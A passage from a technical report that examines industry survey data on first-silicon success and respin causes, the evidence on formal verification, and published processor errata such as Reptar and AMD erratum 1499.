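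The fall from 14.4% to 5% compares two years in which Siemens used the same recruitment method, and nonresponse in 2026 was at most about 10% on any question. Siemens calls 2024 the clearest basis for comparison. The fall is still open to doubt, because another survey result changed implausibly fast. The share of FPGA projects with at least one embedded processor was 69% in 2020, according to Foster's slides, 65% in 2024, according to Sigasi, which cites that year's reports, and 98% in 2026. A whole industry is very unlikely to have gone from two-thirds to nearly all in two years after no growth in the previous four. More likely, the sample provider found a different kind of participant, or participants understood the question differently. The corresponding figure for IC/ASIC projects rose from 84% to 97%, a less extreme change that raises the same doubt.

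Siemens acknowledges that participation by CPU, GPU and AI accelerator projects was particularly strong in 2026. It says this fits the growth of these markets, although outside sources do not confirm the exact mix. These chips are among the hardest to design, so a sample that leans towards them should show fewer first-silicon successes.

The mix of designs may account for a large part of the decline, but it would have to be very lopsided to account for all of it. Suppose, at the extreme, that no CPU, GPU or accelerator project in the sample succeeded with its first silicon, and that all other projects still succeeded at the old rate of 30%. The processor and accelerator projects would then have to make up 83% of the sample to bring the average down to 5%. If they made up only 60%, the success rate of the other projects would have to have fallen to 12.5%, less than half the old figure.

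### The sampling error of the 5% figure

Even a perfectly random sample of 320 participants would not give the exact rate for the industry. Five per cent of 320 is 16 people. The usual formula for a 95% interval gives

0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 320) = 0.05 ± 0.024,

or 2.6% to 7.4%. For percentages this close to zero, statisticians prefer the score method, which gives 3.1% to 8.0%. If a tenth of the participants skipped the question, the interval widens only slightly, to between 3.0% and 8.2%.

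Sampling error is therefore a poor explanation for the fall since 2024. The 597 participants in 2024 include those on FPGA projects, but if half of them worked on IC/ASIC projects, the confidence interval for the 14.4% figure runs from about 11% to 19%, well above the one for 2026. The difference would still be statistically significant if only 150 people had answered the question in 2024.

The calculation assumes that every project in the industry was equally likely to be sampled and that each participant describes a different project, but neither is certain. Colleagues on one team would report the same respin several times. If the 320 participants described only 160 different projects, the interval would widen to 2.6% to 9.6%. It would still leave out the larger errors, which come from who signs up with a sample provider, who passes the qualifying questions, and what each participant counts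 as a required spin. No formula gives the size of those errors. A reasonable reading is that first-silicon success has fallen since 2020 and that its present level could be several points away from 5% in either direction, but is more likely above it because the sample leans towards difficult designs.

The exact respin rate does not matter much for judging what gets past the checks before manufacture. In every survey edition since 2010, including those with the older method and larger samples, at least two-thirds of IC/ASIC projects needed a respin after their teams had accepted the design as ready for tape-out.

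### Projects, spins and bugs

The survey's participants report on projects and spins, not on bugs, so a 5% success rate does not show that a design which passed its checks has a 95% chance of having a functional bug.

Problems with analog circuits, power consumption and manufacturing yield also cause respins, as do functional bugs and electrical faults, and a project can have several causes. Some teams also plan extra spins, as OpenTitan did. According to Schirrmeister, some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. Semiconductor Engineering reports that large system vendors who build one-off chips for their own use budget for a respin. A participant on such a project may well answer that it took two spins to reach production, and the survey then counts it with projects that had to repair a dead chip.

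The first-silicon success rate also does not fall in proportion to the number of bugs. Suppose that flaws serious enough to force a respin occur at random, with an average of m per first tape-out. The share of projects with no such flaw is then e^(−m), so a success rate of 30% corresponds to an average of 1.2 flaws, 14.4% to 1.9, and 5% to 3.0. In this simple model, a 2.5-fold increase in serious flaws per design, from 1.2 to 3.0, cuts the success rate to a sixth of its former level. A design with 2.5 times as much logic would produce that result even if engineers caught the same proportion of their mistakes as before.

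Real projects vary much more than the model allows. A project with one serious flaw and a project with fifty can both need two spins, so the average number of flaws could be far higher than 3.0 without changing the survey results. The model does show that first-silicon success can collapse even if checking stays equally good, because the chance that a whole chip is free of serious flaws falls as designs grow.

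The survey's respin rates describe whole chips of a particular size, built by particular teams. If a language model writes one block and the block passes property checking, the result is much smaller than a chip, and neither the 5% nor the old 30% is an estimate of the probability that the block is correct.

### Explanations for the decline

Foster thinks that "complexity itself has changed" and that the 2026 data do not support a single explanation such as a shortage of engineers, schedule pressure or inadequate methods. The typical design now contains processors, accelerators and embedded software and has to meet safety and security requirements, so more of the risk lies in how these parts interact. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes a chip that fails under real operating conditions even though its blocks are correct, its formal properties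 pass and its software boots in emulation. This extends the problem of correct blocks with a wrong protocol between them to firmware, power management and workloads.

The account is plausible, and Foster says that the study does not establish any of these features as a cause. He argues that several indicators have moved together: lower first-silicon success, more accelerator projects, processors in nearly every project, and more respins that participants attribute to firmware, safety and security. But these indicators would also move together, without any change in the industry, if the sample provider recruited more people from large processor projects. And with processors in 97% of projects, too few projects lack one to show whether processors are a cause.

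Others in the industry offered more ordinary explanations for the 2024 figure. Matt Graham of Cadence, another competitor of Siemens, told Semiconductor Engineering that companies which used to make one chip every 18 months now make four or five a year, because chips have become more specialised, and that nobody is hiring enough people for four times as many tape-outs. Ashish Darbari, who runs the formal verification company Axiomise, said that hardware and verification engineers do not always know which features the software needs, and do not test the ones they do not know about. He also said that his company regularly finds bugs in error handling within two or three weeks of starting a project, which he attributed to designers running out of time.

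Brian Bailey, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, argued that there are too few leading-edge designs to account for such a large drop. He suspected that companies of all kinds are rushing into projects because they feel pressure to have an AI strategy, while verification tools have not become much more productive. In the comments, he added that companies may have cut costs during a slowdown in the semiconductor market. He acknowledged that the survey does not identify a cause and that he was only looking at what else had changed in the same period.

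Inexperience is another possible cause. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that many companies lack the skills to design very complex chips or are new to designing them. In his blog post, he described industries that once bought standard chips and now design their own, and he warned that custom silicon is risky without organisational maturity and disciplined verification. Siemens' paper on static and formal verification cites a forecast that demand for chip designers in North America will grow by 50% by 2030 while the number of graduates grows by 1%.

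All of these people except Bailey work for companies that sell verification tools or services, and all of them were interpreting the same survey, so their agreement that success has fallen is not independent confirmation. If Foster is right about interactions, a team could complete every block-level proof and still need a respin, and better proofs of single blocks would help little. If Graham and Darbari are right about time and staff, existing methods could have caught many of the missed bugs, but teams did not finish the work. If some respins were planned, part of the decline has nothing to do with bugs. Separating these explanations would require first-silicon success rates broken down by the company's experience, the number of chips its engineers work on at once, and whether the team had planned the respin.

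## Causes of respins, and whether users of formal methods do better

The industry survey also asks which kinds of flaw led to a respin. Foster reported that logic or functional flaws were the most common in 2014, and Clarke reported that they still were in 2024. For 2026, Siemens calls them a major contributor but doesn't rank them, and also mentions firmware, safety, security, power, clocking and timing.

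### Types of flaw

SemiWiki reported that Foster, in a conference talk on the 2022 results, attributed about 50% of failures to logic or functional flaws. Analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield came next, in that order. The table's IC/ASIC percentages for analog tuning, safety and security are from Foster's 2020 report. Safety and security flaws appeared to be less common in 2022, according to Siemens. SemiWiki's fuller 2022 breakdown for FPGAs covers bugs that escaped into production. The last column of the table follows from what the RTL describes.

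| Type of flaw | IC/ASIC respins | FPGA production escapes (2022) | Can a check of the RTL find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic or functional | about 50% (2022) | 53% | Yes |
| Tuning of analog circuits | 41% (2020) | – | No |
| Firmware | – | 31% | Only if the check includes the firmware |
| Clocking | fourth (2022) | 29% | Partly, with specialised tools |
| Timing, path too slow | – | 28% | No |
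| Timing, path too fast | – | 21% | No |
| Mixed-signal interface | – | 18% | Only on the digital side |
| Power consumption | third (2022) | – | No |
| Safety feature | 11% (2020) | 9% | Mostly |
| Security feature | 10% (2020) | 8% | Mostly |

A signal on a slow path arrives after the clock pulse that should capture it, while a signal on a fast path arrives so early that it overwrites the previous value. A mixed-signal interface connects digital logic to analog circuits.

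The FPGA percentages add up to 197% because participants name every type of flaw that affected a project. If the percentages are shares of the projects that had an escape, participants named about two types per project on average. The IC/ASIC figures overlap in the same way, so perfect functional verification would have prevented fewer than 50% of respins. A chip with both a logic bug and a badly tuned analog circuit needs new masks even if the engineers catch the logic bug in time. If functional flaws affected 50% of projects with a respin, analog flaws affected 41%, and the two were unrelated, only about 30% of these projects would have had a functional flaw and no analog one. Some of those would have needed a respin for other reasons anyway.

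### Respins without a functional bug

If the 50% is a share of projects with a respin, then about 38% of all IC/ASIC projects in 2022 had a respin to which a logic or functional flaw contributed, since 76% needed a respin. The true share for functional bugs is probably somewhat higher, because participants may have put some of them in other categories. They could have counted a missing synchronizer between two clocks as a clocking flaw, or faulty access control as a security flaw.

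First-silicon success can also fall while functional verification improves. It dipped to 26% in 2018, but Foster found that functional and clocking flaws had become less common causes of respins since 2012. He attributed the dip to signal paths that were too slow or too fast, mixed-signal problems and IR drop (voltage loss along the chip's power wiring). Two years earlier, he had noticed a spike in respins due to power problems.

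Analog flaws nearly doubled in 2020. Foster wondered whether this was an anomaly, but Siemens found the same problem again in 2022. The most advanced manufacturing processes accounted for only about 16% of cases. Nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates had a respin for analog reasons, and Siemens suggested that sensor chips for cars and connected devices might explain this. In 2020, however, the largest designs were the most affected, according to Semiconductor Engineering, so the breakdown by size varies too much between surveys to support strong conclusions. Proofs about digital logic could not have prevented these analog respins.

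In its quarterly results of August 2024, Nvidia announced that it had changed a mask for Blackwell, its processor for AI data centres, to improve production yield, the share of manufactured chips that work. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that no functional changes had been necessary. In October, he said that a design flaw had lowered the yield and that Nvidia was entirely to blame, but that the chip was functional. These are Nvidia's own statements, and the company had an interest in reassuring customers. If they are accurate, a participant from the project could truthfully have reported a respin caused by a design flaw, even though neither equivalence checking nor property checking had missed anything.

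### Root causes of functional flaws

Survey participants also reported the root causes of functional flaws. Design errors were the most common answer in both 2020 and 2022, and Foster described the situation as worsening. Participants also named specifications that changed, were incorrect or were incomplete. Blocks reused from earlier projects or bought from another company contributed less than design errors, according to SemiWiki. For 2024, Schirrmeister told Semiconductor Engineering that 70% of respins were "design errors due to changes in the spec". The survey lists design errors and specification changes as separate causes, so it is unclear what the 70% measures.

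The answers about specifications match the gaps in a proof fairly well. An incorrect specification leads to wrong properties, and an incomplete one leads to missing properties. The designers of two neighbouring blocks may also guess differently about what the specification omits, which leads to false assumptions or a faulty protocol between correct blocks. A late change to the specification can make a property obsolete or an assumption false after the proof has passed. Reused and purchased blocks carry a similar risk, because their makers verified them under assumptions that may not hold in the new design. Differences between the silicon and the model mostly appear under clocking, timing and power in the list of flaw types.

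The most common answer, "design error", describes how a bug arose and not how it got past the checks, so it does not correspond to any one gap. The arbiter with grants wired directly to its requests contains a design error whether the engineers left out the property, hid the violation with a false assumption, or never used property checking on it.

Property checking works best for finding where the RTL departs from a correct specification. Design errors are prominent among the survey's root causes, which therefore suggests that many faulty blocks never had a complete proof. The list of root causes cannot confirm this because it does not show which checks a faulty block had passed.

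### How many projects use formal methods

In 2022, 35% of IC/ASIC projects used property checking and 32% used automatic formal applications, according to SemiWiki. These applications generate their own properties for one narrow purpose, such as checking that the wires between blocks match a list of intended connections. Some projects used both, so the share that used at least one was between 35% and 67%. Neither figure covers equivalence checking.

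Foster's 2020 report gave annual growth rates of 6.7% for property checking and 13.2% for the automatic applications. Sigasi cites lower rates from the 2024 edition, 5.8% and 8.7%. Extrapolating from those rates gives 2024 estimates of about 39% of projects for property checking and about 38% for the automatic applications, but these are not survey results. For 2026, Siemens says only that adoption of formal verification has grown over the years.

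The survey measures how many projects use a method, not how much of the design it covers. A project that proved three properties of one arbiter counts the same as one that verified a whole execution cluster. SemiWiki's *An Enduring Growth Challenge for Formal Verification* attributes about half of reported formal use to ready-made applications and finds that the benefit falls well short of what formal methods could deliver. Its evidence is anecdotal and comes from companies such as Axiomise, which sells formal verification services.

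These figures limit what we can infer about formal verification from the respin rate. In 2022, 65% of IC/ASIC projects did no property checking of their own, so the bugs in their first silicon don't show that property checking missed anything.

These totals also limit how high the success rate among users of property checking can have been. Suppose that at least 35% of IC/ASIC projects used property checking in 2026, as in 2022. Only 5% of projects had first-silicon success, so even if all the successful projects used property checking, the success rate among users was at most about 14%. Using property checking somewhere in a project was therefore far from a guarantee of first-silicon success. The totals don't show whether users did better than non-users. At 35% usage, they are compatible with 14% success for users and none for non-users, or with none for users and about 8% for non-users.

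### Why the two trends say little about effectiveness

Adoption of formal methods has risen while first-silicon success has fallen. Even setting aside the 2024 change in recruitment, this does not show that the methods are ineffective. Teams with difficult designs have more reason to use property checking, and those designs are also more likely to need a respin.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose property checking raises the success rate from 40% to 50% on easy projects and from 10% to 15% on hard ones, and that 20% of easy projects and 80% of hard ones use it.

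| | Without property checking | With property checking |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy projects | 32 of 80 succeed (40%) | 10 of 20 succeed (50%) |
| 100 hard projects | 2 of 20 succeed (10%) | 12 of 80 succeed (15%) |
| All 200 projects | 34 of 100 succeed (34%) | 22 of 100 succeed (22%) |

Users of formal methods can do worse overall, even if the methods help on both easy and hard projects, when they take on more of the hard ones. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. If the industry takes on more hard projects each year, the success rate can fall while adoption rises, and it might have fallen further without formal methods. This possibility isn't evidence that formal methods help, because someone could make the same argument for a method that did nothing.

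The survey would also probably miss the benefit of property checking if teams used it on only a small part of their logic, even if it caught every functional flaw there. In the simple model in which serious flaws occur at random, a success rate of 24% corresponds to an average of 1.43 flaws per first tape-out. Suppose that half of these flaws are functional and that a team uses property checking on a fifth of its logic, where it catches every functional flaw. The average falls by a tenth, to 1.28, and the success rate rises from 24% to 28%. If 55% of the 980 participants in 2022 worked on IC/ASIC projects, as in 2020, a difference of up to about 8 points between users and non-users, twice the gain in this example, could easily be due to chance.

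### The survey's own comparisons

Siemens has made several comparisons within a single edition, which avoid the problem of changes over time. Clarke reports from the 2024 data that projects using formal verification "and other advanced verification systems" have fewer respins. This is the most direct statement that users of formal methods do better, but he gives no figures and does not separate formal verification from the other systems.

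In earlier editions, Siemens found a similar pattern for verification maturity, its term for how widely a project has adopted established verification techniques. Siemens' *Conclusion* to the 2016 study reports that more mature IC/ASIC projects were more likely to achieve first-silicon success, and that more mature FPGA projects were less likely to let a non-trivial bug escape into production. In 2020, Siemens compared the techniques used by FPGA projects with and without such an escape. The projects without one had adopted more techniques, and the difference was statistically significant. But Siemens acknowledged that it could not tell from the data whether projects had used any particular technique effectively.

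The pattern could easily arise even if formal verification contributed nothing. A company that can afford formal specialists is also likely to have experienced designers, better simulation, more computers and more careful reviews. These advantages would make formal methods look better than they are, while the difficulty of the projects that adopt them would make them look worse. The published comparisons don't show which effect is larger. The FPGA results also include only the escapes that teams know about, so a careful team may find more of its own bugs after release and appear to have done worse.

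Surprisingly, large designs achieved first-silicon success more often than small ones in the 2014 study, at 34% for designs with more than 80 million gates against 27% for those with fewer than 5 million. Siemens' *Conclusion* to that study describes the difference as statistically significant, and the 2016 study found the same tendency. Teams working on small designs were less likely to use code coverage, functional coverage, assertions and random simulation, and had fewer verification engineers per designer. Siemens suggested this might be one reason for their lower success. Siemens groups all four techniques with simulation, so this comparison is not evidence about property checking.

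Size is also a poor measure of how much new logic a team has to verify. Some very large designs consist mainly of existing or purchased blocks, and their teams concentrate on connecting them. Small designs may contain a lot of analog circuitry. If the smallest designs already had a high rate of analog respins in 2014, as they did in 2022, that rate, rather than verification, could explain some of the difference.

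Safety-critical projects provide another comparison, because their teams must follow a prescribed process, such as DO-254 for aircraft electronics or ISO 26262 for cars. Siemens compared these projects with others in 2016, for both IC/ASIC and FPGA designs, and concluded that a process adopted to ensure safety "does not necessarily ensure quality". It reached the same conclusion for FPGA projects in 2020. Siemens pointed out that safety features are often complex and make verification harder. Safety-critical projects may therefore start with more opportunities for error, so the process could remove many bugs and still leave results similar to those of other projects.

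The composition of this group also varies. The share of IC/ASIC projects that reported working under a safety standard fell from 59% in 2018 to 42% in 2020, and Foster suspected an anomaly in the 2018 data. The comparison is still a useful warning that requiring a more rigorous process is not enough to show that fewer bugs get through.

### Data that could answer the question

A better study would count bugs per block instead of respins per project. For every functional bug found after tape-out, it would record which block contained the bug and which checks that block had passed. If engineers had used property checking on the block, the record would include the properties, the assumptions, the depth of each proof and the reason the check missed the bug. The study would also need the number and size of blocks checked this way and of blocks that were not, including those with no known bugs.

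Researchers could then compare bugs per thousand lines of new RTL across blocks in the same chip, which share a company, a schedule and, to a large extent, a specification process. The number of bugs each earlier check found would matter too, because two blocks with one escaped bug each may have started with very different numbers of bugs. SemiWiki cites a rule of thumb of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines of new code, so a block of 10,000 lines would start with 150 to 500.

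Even this comparison would not be entirely fair, because teams choose which blocks to verify formally. They may pick the ones that worry them most, or the ones whose behaviour is easiest to state as properties. Choosing at random among similar blocks would remove this bias, but few companies would want to run such an experiment on a commercial chip. An easier alternative is to record before tape-out which blocks have complete proofs, then count bugs in all blocks by the same rules.

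The existing survey could provide part of the answer. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Data Atlas* (2026) contains charts, question wording and response rates, but comparing users of formal methods with non-users of similar experience and design type would require participants' individual anonymous answers. The comparison would also need a better measure of success, because the 16 or so first-silicon successes in 2026 are too few to divide by method, design type and experience. Counting the functional bugs found in first silicon would use information from every project. Semiconductor Engineering's *How can formal verification help?* likewise calls for data on how formal adoption affects finding and avoiding bugs, but leaves open whether chipmakers would be willing to disclose it.

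## Bugs in shipped processors: what published errata show

Processor makers publish errata, which describe individual bugs in the chips they sell, but they don't publish bug counts per block. Each bug reached production either because every stage of checking missed it or because the maker found it in the samples and shipped the chip anyway. Unlike a respin rate, an erratum describes which behaviour went wrong and under what conditions.

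### The contents of an errata list

Intel (2026) defines errata as design defects or errors that may cause a processor to deviate from its published specifications. Its list for the Core Series 3, a current processor family, had 37 entries in July 2026. Each entry describes the problem, its implications, any workaround and the status of a fix. For example, a USB port begins a connection with a burst of 16 short signals, but on some ports the controller may send only 15. The receiving device needs to detect just two, so Intel knows of no functional consequence, although the port may fail a compliance test that counts the signals. Engineers could easily have written this requirement as a property, but the list doesn't show whether anyone did.

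Going by the titles, nine of the 37 errata are about USB and seven are about performance counters, which count events inside the processor to help programmers speed up their code. None describes a wrong result from an arithmetic instruction. At least five involve voltages, temperature or the timing of electrical signals, so some errata are not functional bugs of the kind that matters for formal verification.

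AMD's errata lists have a similar format. AMD (2025) describes 66 errata in the revision guide for its EPYC 9004 server processors, and gives each one's potential effect on the system, a suggested workaround and any plans for a fix.

### Repairs after release

A microcode update can repair some bugs without new silicon. According to *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019), the motherboard's firmware or the operating system loads the update early during startup. The update contains new microinstructions and triggers that determine when the processor uses them. When an instruction matches a trigger, the processor takes microinstructions from a small patch memory instead of the permanent microcode. The patch memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the computer must reload the update at every start.

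AMD used this method for a bug in its Zen 2 processors that could discard changes a program had made to certain registers. In *XSAVES Instruction May Fail to Save XMM Registers*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy confirmed that he could no longer reproduce the bug after the August 2022 update. The update mechanism can also have bugs. According to one EPYC 9004 erratum, the system may behave unpredictably if it loads a microcode patch while the other thread on the same core is halted.

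Microcode is a poor remedy for bugs that depend on a rare combination of events. In *Patching Processor Design Errors with Programmable Hardware*, Sarangi, Narayanasamy and colleagues (2007) describe an AMD processor bug that made the AAM instruction fail only under a very specific condition in the pipeline, which executes instructions in overlapping stages. A microcode patch could insert delays, but it would slow down every use of AAM to prevent a failure that almost never happens. For many other bugs, they found it unclear how to build a patch from microcode alone.

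Makers can also recommend switching off the feature that contains the bug, usually through a firmware setting. For one bug in the Pentium 4, the workaround was to disable prefetching, which loads data before it is needed. The processor then works correctly but more slowly.

Another option is to change the software so that it never triggers the bug. For example, a compiler can avoid placing two particular instructions next to each other. Sarangi and colleagues report that the computer maker DEC did this successfully because it controlled the operating system and compilers for its processors. Makers of mainstream processors don't have that control, but they can sometimes ask for a simple precaution. One erratum in the EPYC 9004 affects devices that access certain memory addresses directly, and AMD's workaround is for system software to reserve a 4-gigabyte range of addresses so that nothing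 uses it.

A new stepping (a revision of the silicon) can remove a bug completely, but it requires new masks, and existing customers benefit only if the maker replaces their chips. The correction may also introduce new bugs. AMD made the EPYC 9004 in two revisions, and 63 of its 66 published errata apply to both.

Makers often leave the silicon as it is. Intel marks 36 of its 37 errata "No Fix", meaning it has no plans to correct them, though a few have workarounds. This is reasonable for a minor bug, such as a USB port that sends 15 signals instead of 16. But if a small chip has no patch memory and no switches to turn off risky features, the only remedy for a bug may be a software workaround or new silicon, whether a person or a language model wrote the RTL.

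### The RemembERR database

In *RemembERR*, Solt, Jattke and Razavi (2022) set out to collect every public erratum for Intel Core and AMD processors from 2008 to 2022. They found 2,563 entries, many of which described the same bug in different products. They compared titles automatically and checked possible duplicates by hand, which reduced the 2,057 Intel entries to 743 unique errata and the 506 AMD entries to 385, for a total of 1,128.

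An Intel bug appeared in 2.8 errata entries on average and an AMD bug in 1.3, so raw counts exaggerate the number of bugs, especially for Intel. *ISAAC* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites over 2,600 Intel and AMD errata as evidence that bugs persist in shipped processors, but the number of separate bugs is probably less than half of that.

Solt and colleagues coded each erratum's triggers, contexts and effects separately. Triggers are the events that provoke the bug, contexts are the operating modes in which it appears, and effects are what someone can observe when it happens. For example, in an Intel erratum that Sun and colleagues reproduce, certain instructions that save the state of the floating-point unit (the trigger) may store an incorrect data pointer (the effect) when the processor is in either of two old operating modes (the context).

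The classification had three levels of detail. A trigger such as writing the value 5 to a particular register became the category "configuration-register write", which belonged to a broader class. The middle level had 60 categories across triggers, contexts and effects. Two researchers independently classified all the errata, using a tool that highlighted relevant words, and spent about 30 hours each. They initially agreed on more than 80% of the classifications and resolved the rest over seven rounds of discussion. This agreement is good evidence that the categories are clear, but the researchers could only classify the conditions that Intel and AMD had chosen to describe.

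The online summary of *RemembERR* reports that 49% of the errata need at least two different kinds of trigger. The true share is probably higher, because makers often leave conditions out. Combinations are hard to test because their number grows quickly. With 30 kinds of trigger, a test plan has to cover 30 single triggers, 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and within each group the timing may matter too. However, around half of the bugs escaped even though they have only one known kind of trigger.

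A bug causes harm only when all its triggers occur, but observing any one of its effects is enough to detect it. In property checking, engineers therefore don't need a property for every effect, because one that forbids any of them will fail and reveal the bug. But an assumption that rules out even one trigger will hide the bug, however good the properties are.

The most common triggers were writes to configuration registers, transitions between power states, and power throttling, in which the processor slows down to save power or limit heat. An engineer can easily exclude all three from a proof by accident, by assuming that the block's configuration is fixed and its power is always on. These triggers also tend to involve several blocks and some firmware, so even a complete set of proofs for single blocks may not cover them.

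According to the summary, over two-thirds of errata occur in virtual-machine guests or system management mode. A virtual-machine guest is an operating system that runs under the control of another program, as is usual in cloud computing, and system management mode is a special mode for the computer's firmware. The share probably covers only errata that have a context listed, since many have none. In Intel's July 2026 list, only a handful of the 37 titles concern virtual machines. It is still reasonable to conclude that these modes deserve more testing than they get.

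Of the Intel errata, 35.9% (roughly 267 bugs) had no suggested workaround, compared with 28.1% (roughly 108) for AMD. These figures don't measure severity, since a maker may see no need for a workaround when the effect is trivial.

Some Intel bugs survived through eleven generations of processors. One reason may be that Intel knew about them and considered them too minor to justify the risk of a change. But their survival also shows that logic can ship in very large numbers for years with the same error, so a block still needs checking even if it has already been used in a successful product.

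### Which parts of the processor contain the bugs

Sarangi and colleagues had earlier studied 63 errata for AMD's Athlon 64 and Opteron processors and 109 for a later version of the Pentium 4. They classified the errata mainly by the part or function of the processor that went wrong.

| Part or function | AMD (63 errata) | Pentium 4 (109 errata) |
|---|---|---|
| Recently added features, such as 64-bit operation, power management and virtualization | 13 | 37 |
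| Memory, interrupts and communication between processors | 25 | 30 |
| Error reporting, debugging and exceptions | 13 | 22 |
| Pipeline core | 7 | 18 |
| Clock frequency and electrical behaviour | 9 | 5 |
| Other | 2 | 1 |

The columns add up to more than the number of errata because a few errata belong in two categories. Only 11% of the AMD errata and 17% of the Pentium 4 errata were in the pipeline core, where the processor carries out its instructions. This does not prove that makers verify the core better, because the lists don't give the amount of logic in each part. But engineers can also state the correct result most easily in the core. The specification for an addition is a line of mathematics, while the specification for a memory system that serves several processors at once is a long set of rules about which orders of events are acceptable.

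These percentages are hard to compare directly with those of Solt and colleagues, who classified bugs by what triggers them. Both studies found that many bugs lie in interactions and supporting functions rather than in ordinary calculation. Power management was a fairly new feature in 2007, when it accounted for 11% of the AMD errata and 4% of those for the Pentium 4. In *Patching Processor Design Errors* (2006), Narayanasamy, Carneal and Calder attribute the low Pentium 4 figure partly to their counting some power bugs under Hyper-Threading, which lets one core run two threads. By 2022, power transitions were among the leading triggers, although power management was no longer new.

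These bugs vary in importance. Sarangi and colleagues counted an erratum as important if it could cause real trouble for a customer, or if it had appeared only in contrived laboratory tests but the maker still planned to fix it. They put the share of important errata at about 90%, but their data give 90% for AMD and only 83% for the Pentium 4. *SPECS* (2015) applied a narrower standard to 301 errata from seven years of commercial processors and classified 28, or 9%, as critical for security.

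### Reptar: a meaningless prefix that changed the result

In August 2023, an automated test at Google produced a strange failure on Intel processors. Tavis Ormandy's *Reptar* explains the bug and how his colleagues found it.

The bug involves the instruction "rep movsb", a standard way to copy a block of memory. Movsb copies one byte, and the prefix "rep" makes the processor repeat it. Another prefix, "rex", supplies extra bits for naming registers. Older processors had eight general-purpose registers, so three bits were enough to name one, but newer processors have sixteen and need a fourth bit. Movsb always uses the same registers, so it doesn't need the extra bits. Intel's processors normally ignore such redundant prefixes, and compilers sometimes add them to make an instruction longer.

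Intel then introduced an optimization for copies of up to 128 bytes, called fast short repeat move. On processors with this feature, adding a redundant rex prefix to the copy instruction could have unpredictable results. Programs jumped to the wrong place or ignored jumps, and the processor recorded the wrong address for the current instruction. When several cores triggered the bug at the same time, the processor could report a hardware error and halt. An unprivileged program inside a virtual machine could cause this, which is serious for cloud providers because other customers may share the physical machine.

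Ormandy and his colleagues could not see inside the processor, so their explanation is a theory. They believe the processor's instruction decoder miscalculates the length of the copy instruction. For example, if the instruction starts at address 100 and is three bytes long, the next one starts at 103. A processor that counts only two bytes will record the next instruction at 102, and everything that relies on this address will be wrong.

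The test that exposed the bug generates a random program in two forms that should do the same thing, runs both, and compares the final states. As in equivalence checking, nobody has to specify the correct result. The test can only find differences in the programs it tries, and it misses any bug that affects both forms equally. But it runs at full speed on the finished chip, with all of its real blocks, power states and microcode. Several teams at Google found the bug independently, so good random testing could find it.

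The processor violated the requirement that a redundant prefix must not change what an instruction does. That requirement is much easier to state than to prove for every combination of prefix, instruction and optimization. It existed long before the optimization that broke it, so Intel would have had to repeat any earlier proof for the copy instruction on the new design, with the optimization switched on. Intel has not said publicly which checks the logic passed.

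Intel corrected the bug with a microcode update for all affected processors. Users who could not install it could disable the fast copying features through a configuration register, but Ormandy warned that this would significantly reduce performance.

### A false alarm at the end of a code segment

In a more recent case, AMD (2025) added erratum 1499 to the revision guide for its Zen 5 server processor, the EPYC 9005, in March 2025. The erratum concerns code segments, which are regions of memory that hold a program's instructions and have a fixed limit. If a program tries to continue past the limit, the processor should report a violation.

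Suppose the last valid address in a segment is 4095, and the segment's last two bytes contain a conditional branch to address 512, which is inside the segment. If the condition is false, the program continues at 4096, which is outside the segment, and the processor should report a violation. If the condition is true, the program jumps to 512, and the processor should not report one.

Modern processors predict which way a branch will go and start work on the predicted path before the outcome is known. In this case, the processor correctly predicts that the program will jump to 512. The program never reaches 4096, yet the processor may still report a violation.

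AMD lists five conditions for this bug:

- The program uses a non-flat memory model, which divides memory into segments.
- A conditional branch is at the end of the code segment.
- The path without the jump would violate the limit.
- The processor correctly predicts that the program will jump.
- The destination of the jump is inside the segment.

The last two conditions are common, and the third follows almost automatically from the second. The bug is rare because of the first two. Almost all current software uses a flat model, in which one segment covers the whole address space and the limit has no practical effect, so tests based on ordinary software will never trigger the bug. Random tests that do use segments will still miss it unless a branch is right at the end of one.

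Engineers could catch this bug by checking that the processor reports a violation only if the program actually continues past the limit. If the model included the branch predictor and the memory model was unrestricted, a property checker that completed its proof would have to find the bug. If an engineer had assumed a flat memory model to make the proof easier, the same property would have passed. AMD has not published the cause, so it is unclear whether anything like this happened. An earlier edition of the guide lists a similar false violation, which occurs when a program modifies its own code, so this limit check had at least two bugs.

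### Errata added years after launch

AMD published the first edition of its EPYC 9004 guide in December 2022, then added 15 errata in May 2023 and another 23 in November 2025. These additions make up more than half of the 66 errata in the current guide, and some are nontrivial. In one, a pair of instructions may write zeros to half of a register that should contain data. In another, the processor may fetch incorrect instruction bytes.

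Between August 2018 and February 2020, Intel also added seven errata to its list for an older family of Core i7 processors, launched in 2016 (Intel, 2020).

These are publication dates, and the makers may have found the bugs long before. Eight of the errata that AMD added to the EPYC 9004 guide in November 2025 were already in the EPYC 9005 guide by March of that year, under the same numbers and titles. AMD therefore knew about them in the newer processor at least eight months before it listed them for the older one. Of the 37 errata in the EPYC 9005 guide, 11 are also in the EPYC 9004 guide, so bugs pass from one generation to the next at AMD as well.

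Late additions to errata lists are still a reason to keep looking for bugs after tests stop finding them. Sarangi and colleagues report that the rate of new bug discoveries drops almost to zero in the last ten weeks of testing before release. Yet processors go on to accumulate dozens of errata. The drop can mean that few bugs remain, or that the tests have found all the bugs they can.

### Bugs that the lists omit

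Errata lists contain only bugs that someone has found and the maker has decided to publish. A popular server processor has millions of users and attracts security researchers, so its list will be longer than that of an equally faulty chip with a few hundred users. A short or missing list would therefore be very weak evidence of quality for a specialised design, including one that a language model has generated for a single customer.

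Errata lists can also get shorter. AMD says it has deleted errata that it resolved in early revisions of a processor, and that it may delete or renumber errata after reconsidering them. Intel removes errata from its document and archives them once it stops selling the affected stepping. A current document can therefore list fewer bugs than the maker has acknowledged over time.

Many published errata are too vague to explain what went wrong. AMD attributes one erratum in the EPYC 9004 and another in the older Zen 3 family to "a highly specific and detailed set of internal timing conditions". *We saw some really bad Intel CPU bugs in 2015* criticises Intel for similar wording. When a Core processor failed while running Prime95, a program that searches for prime numbers, Intel said only that the processor might hang or behave unpredictably under complex workloads. According to the essay, Intel's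 errata usually give even less detail, because they don't name the program that triggered the bug.

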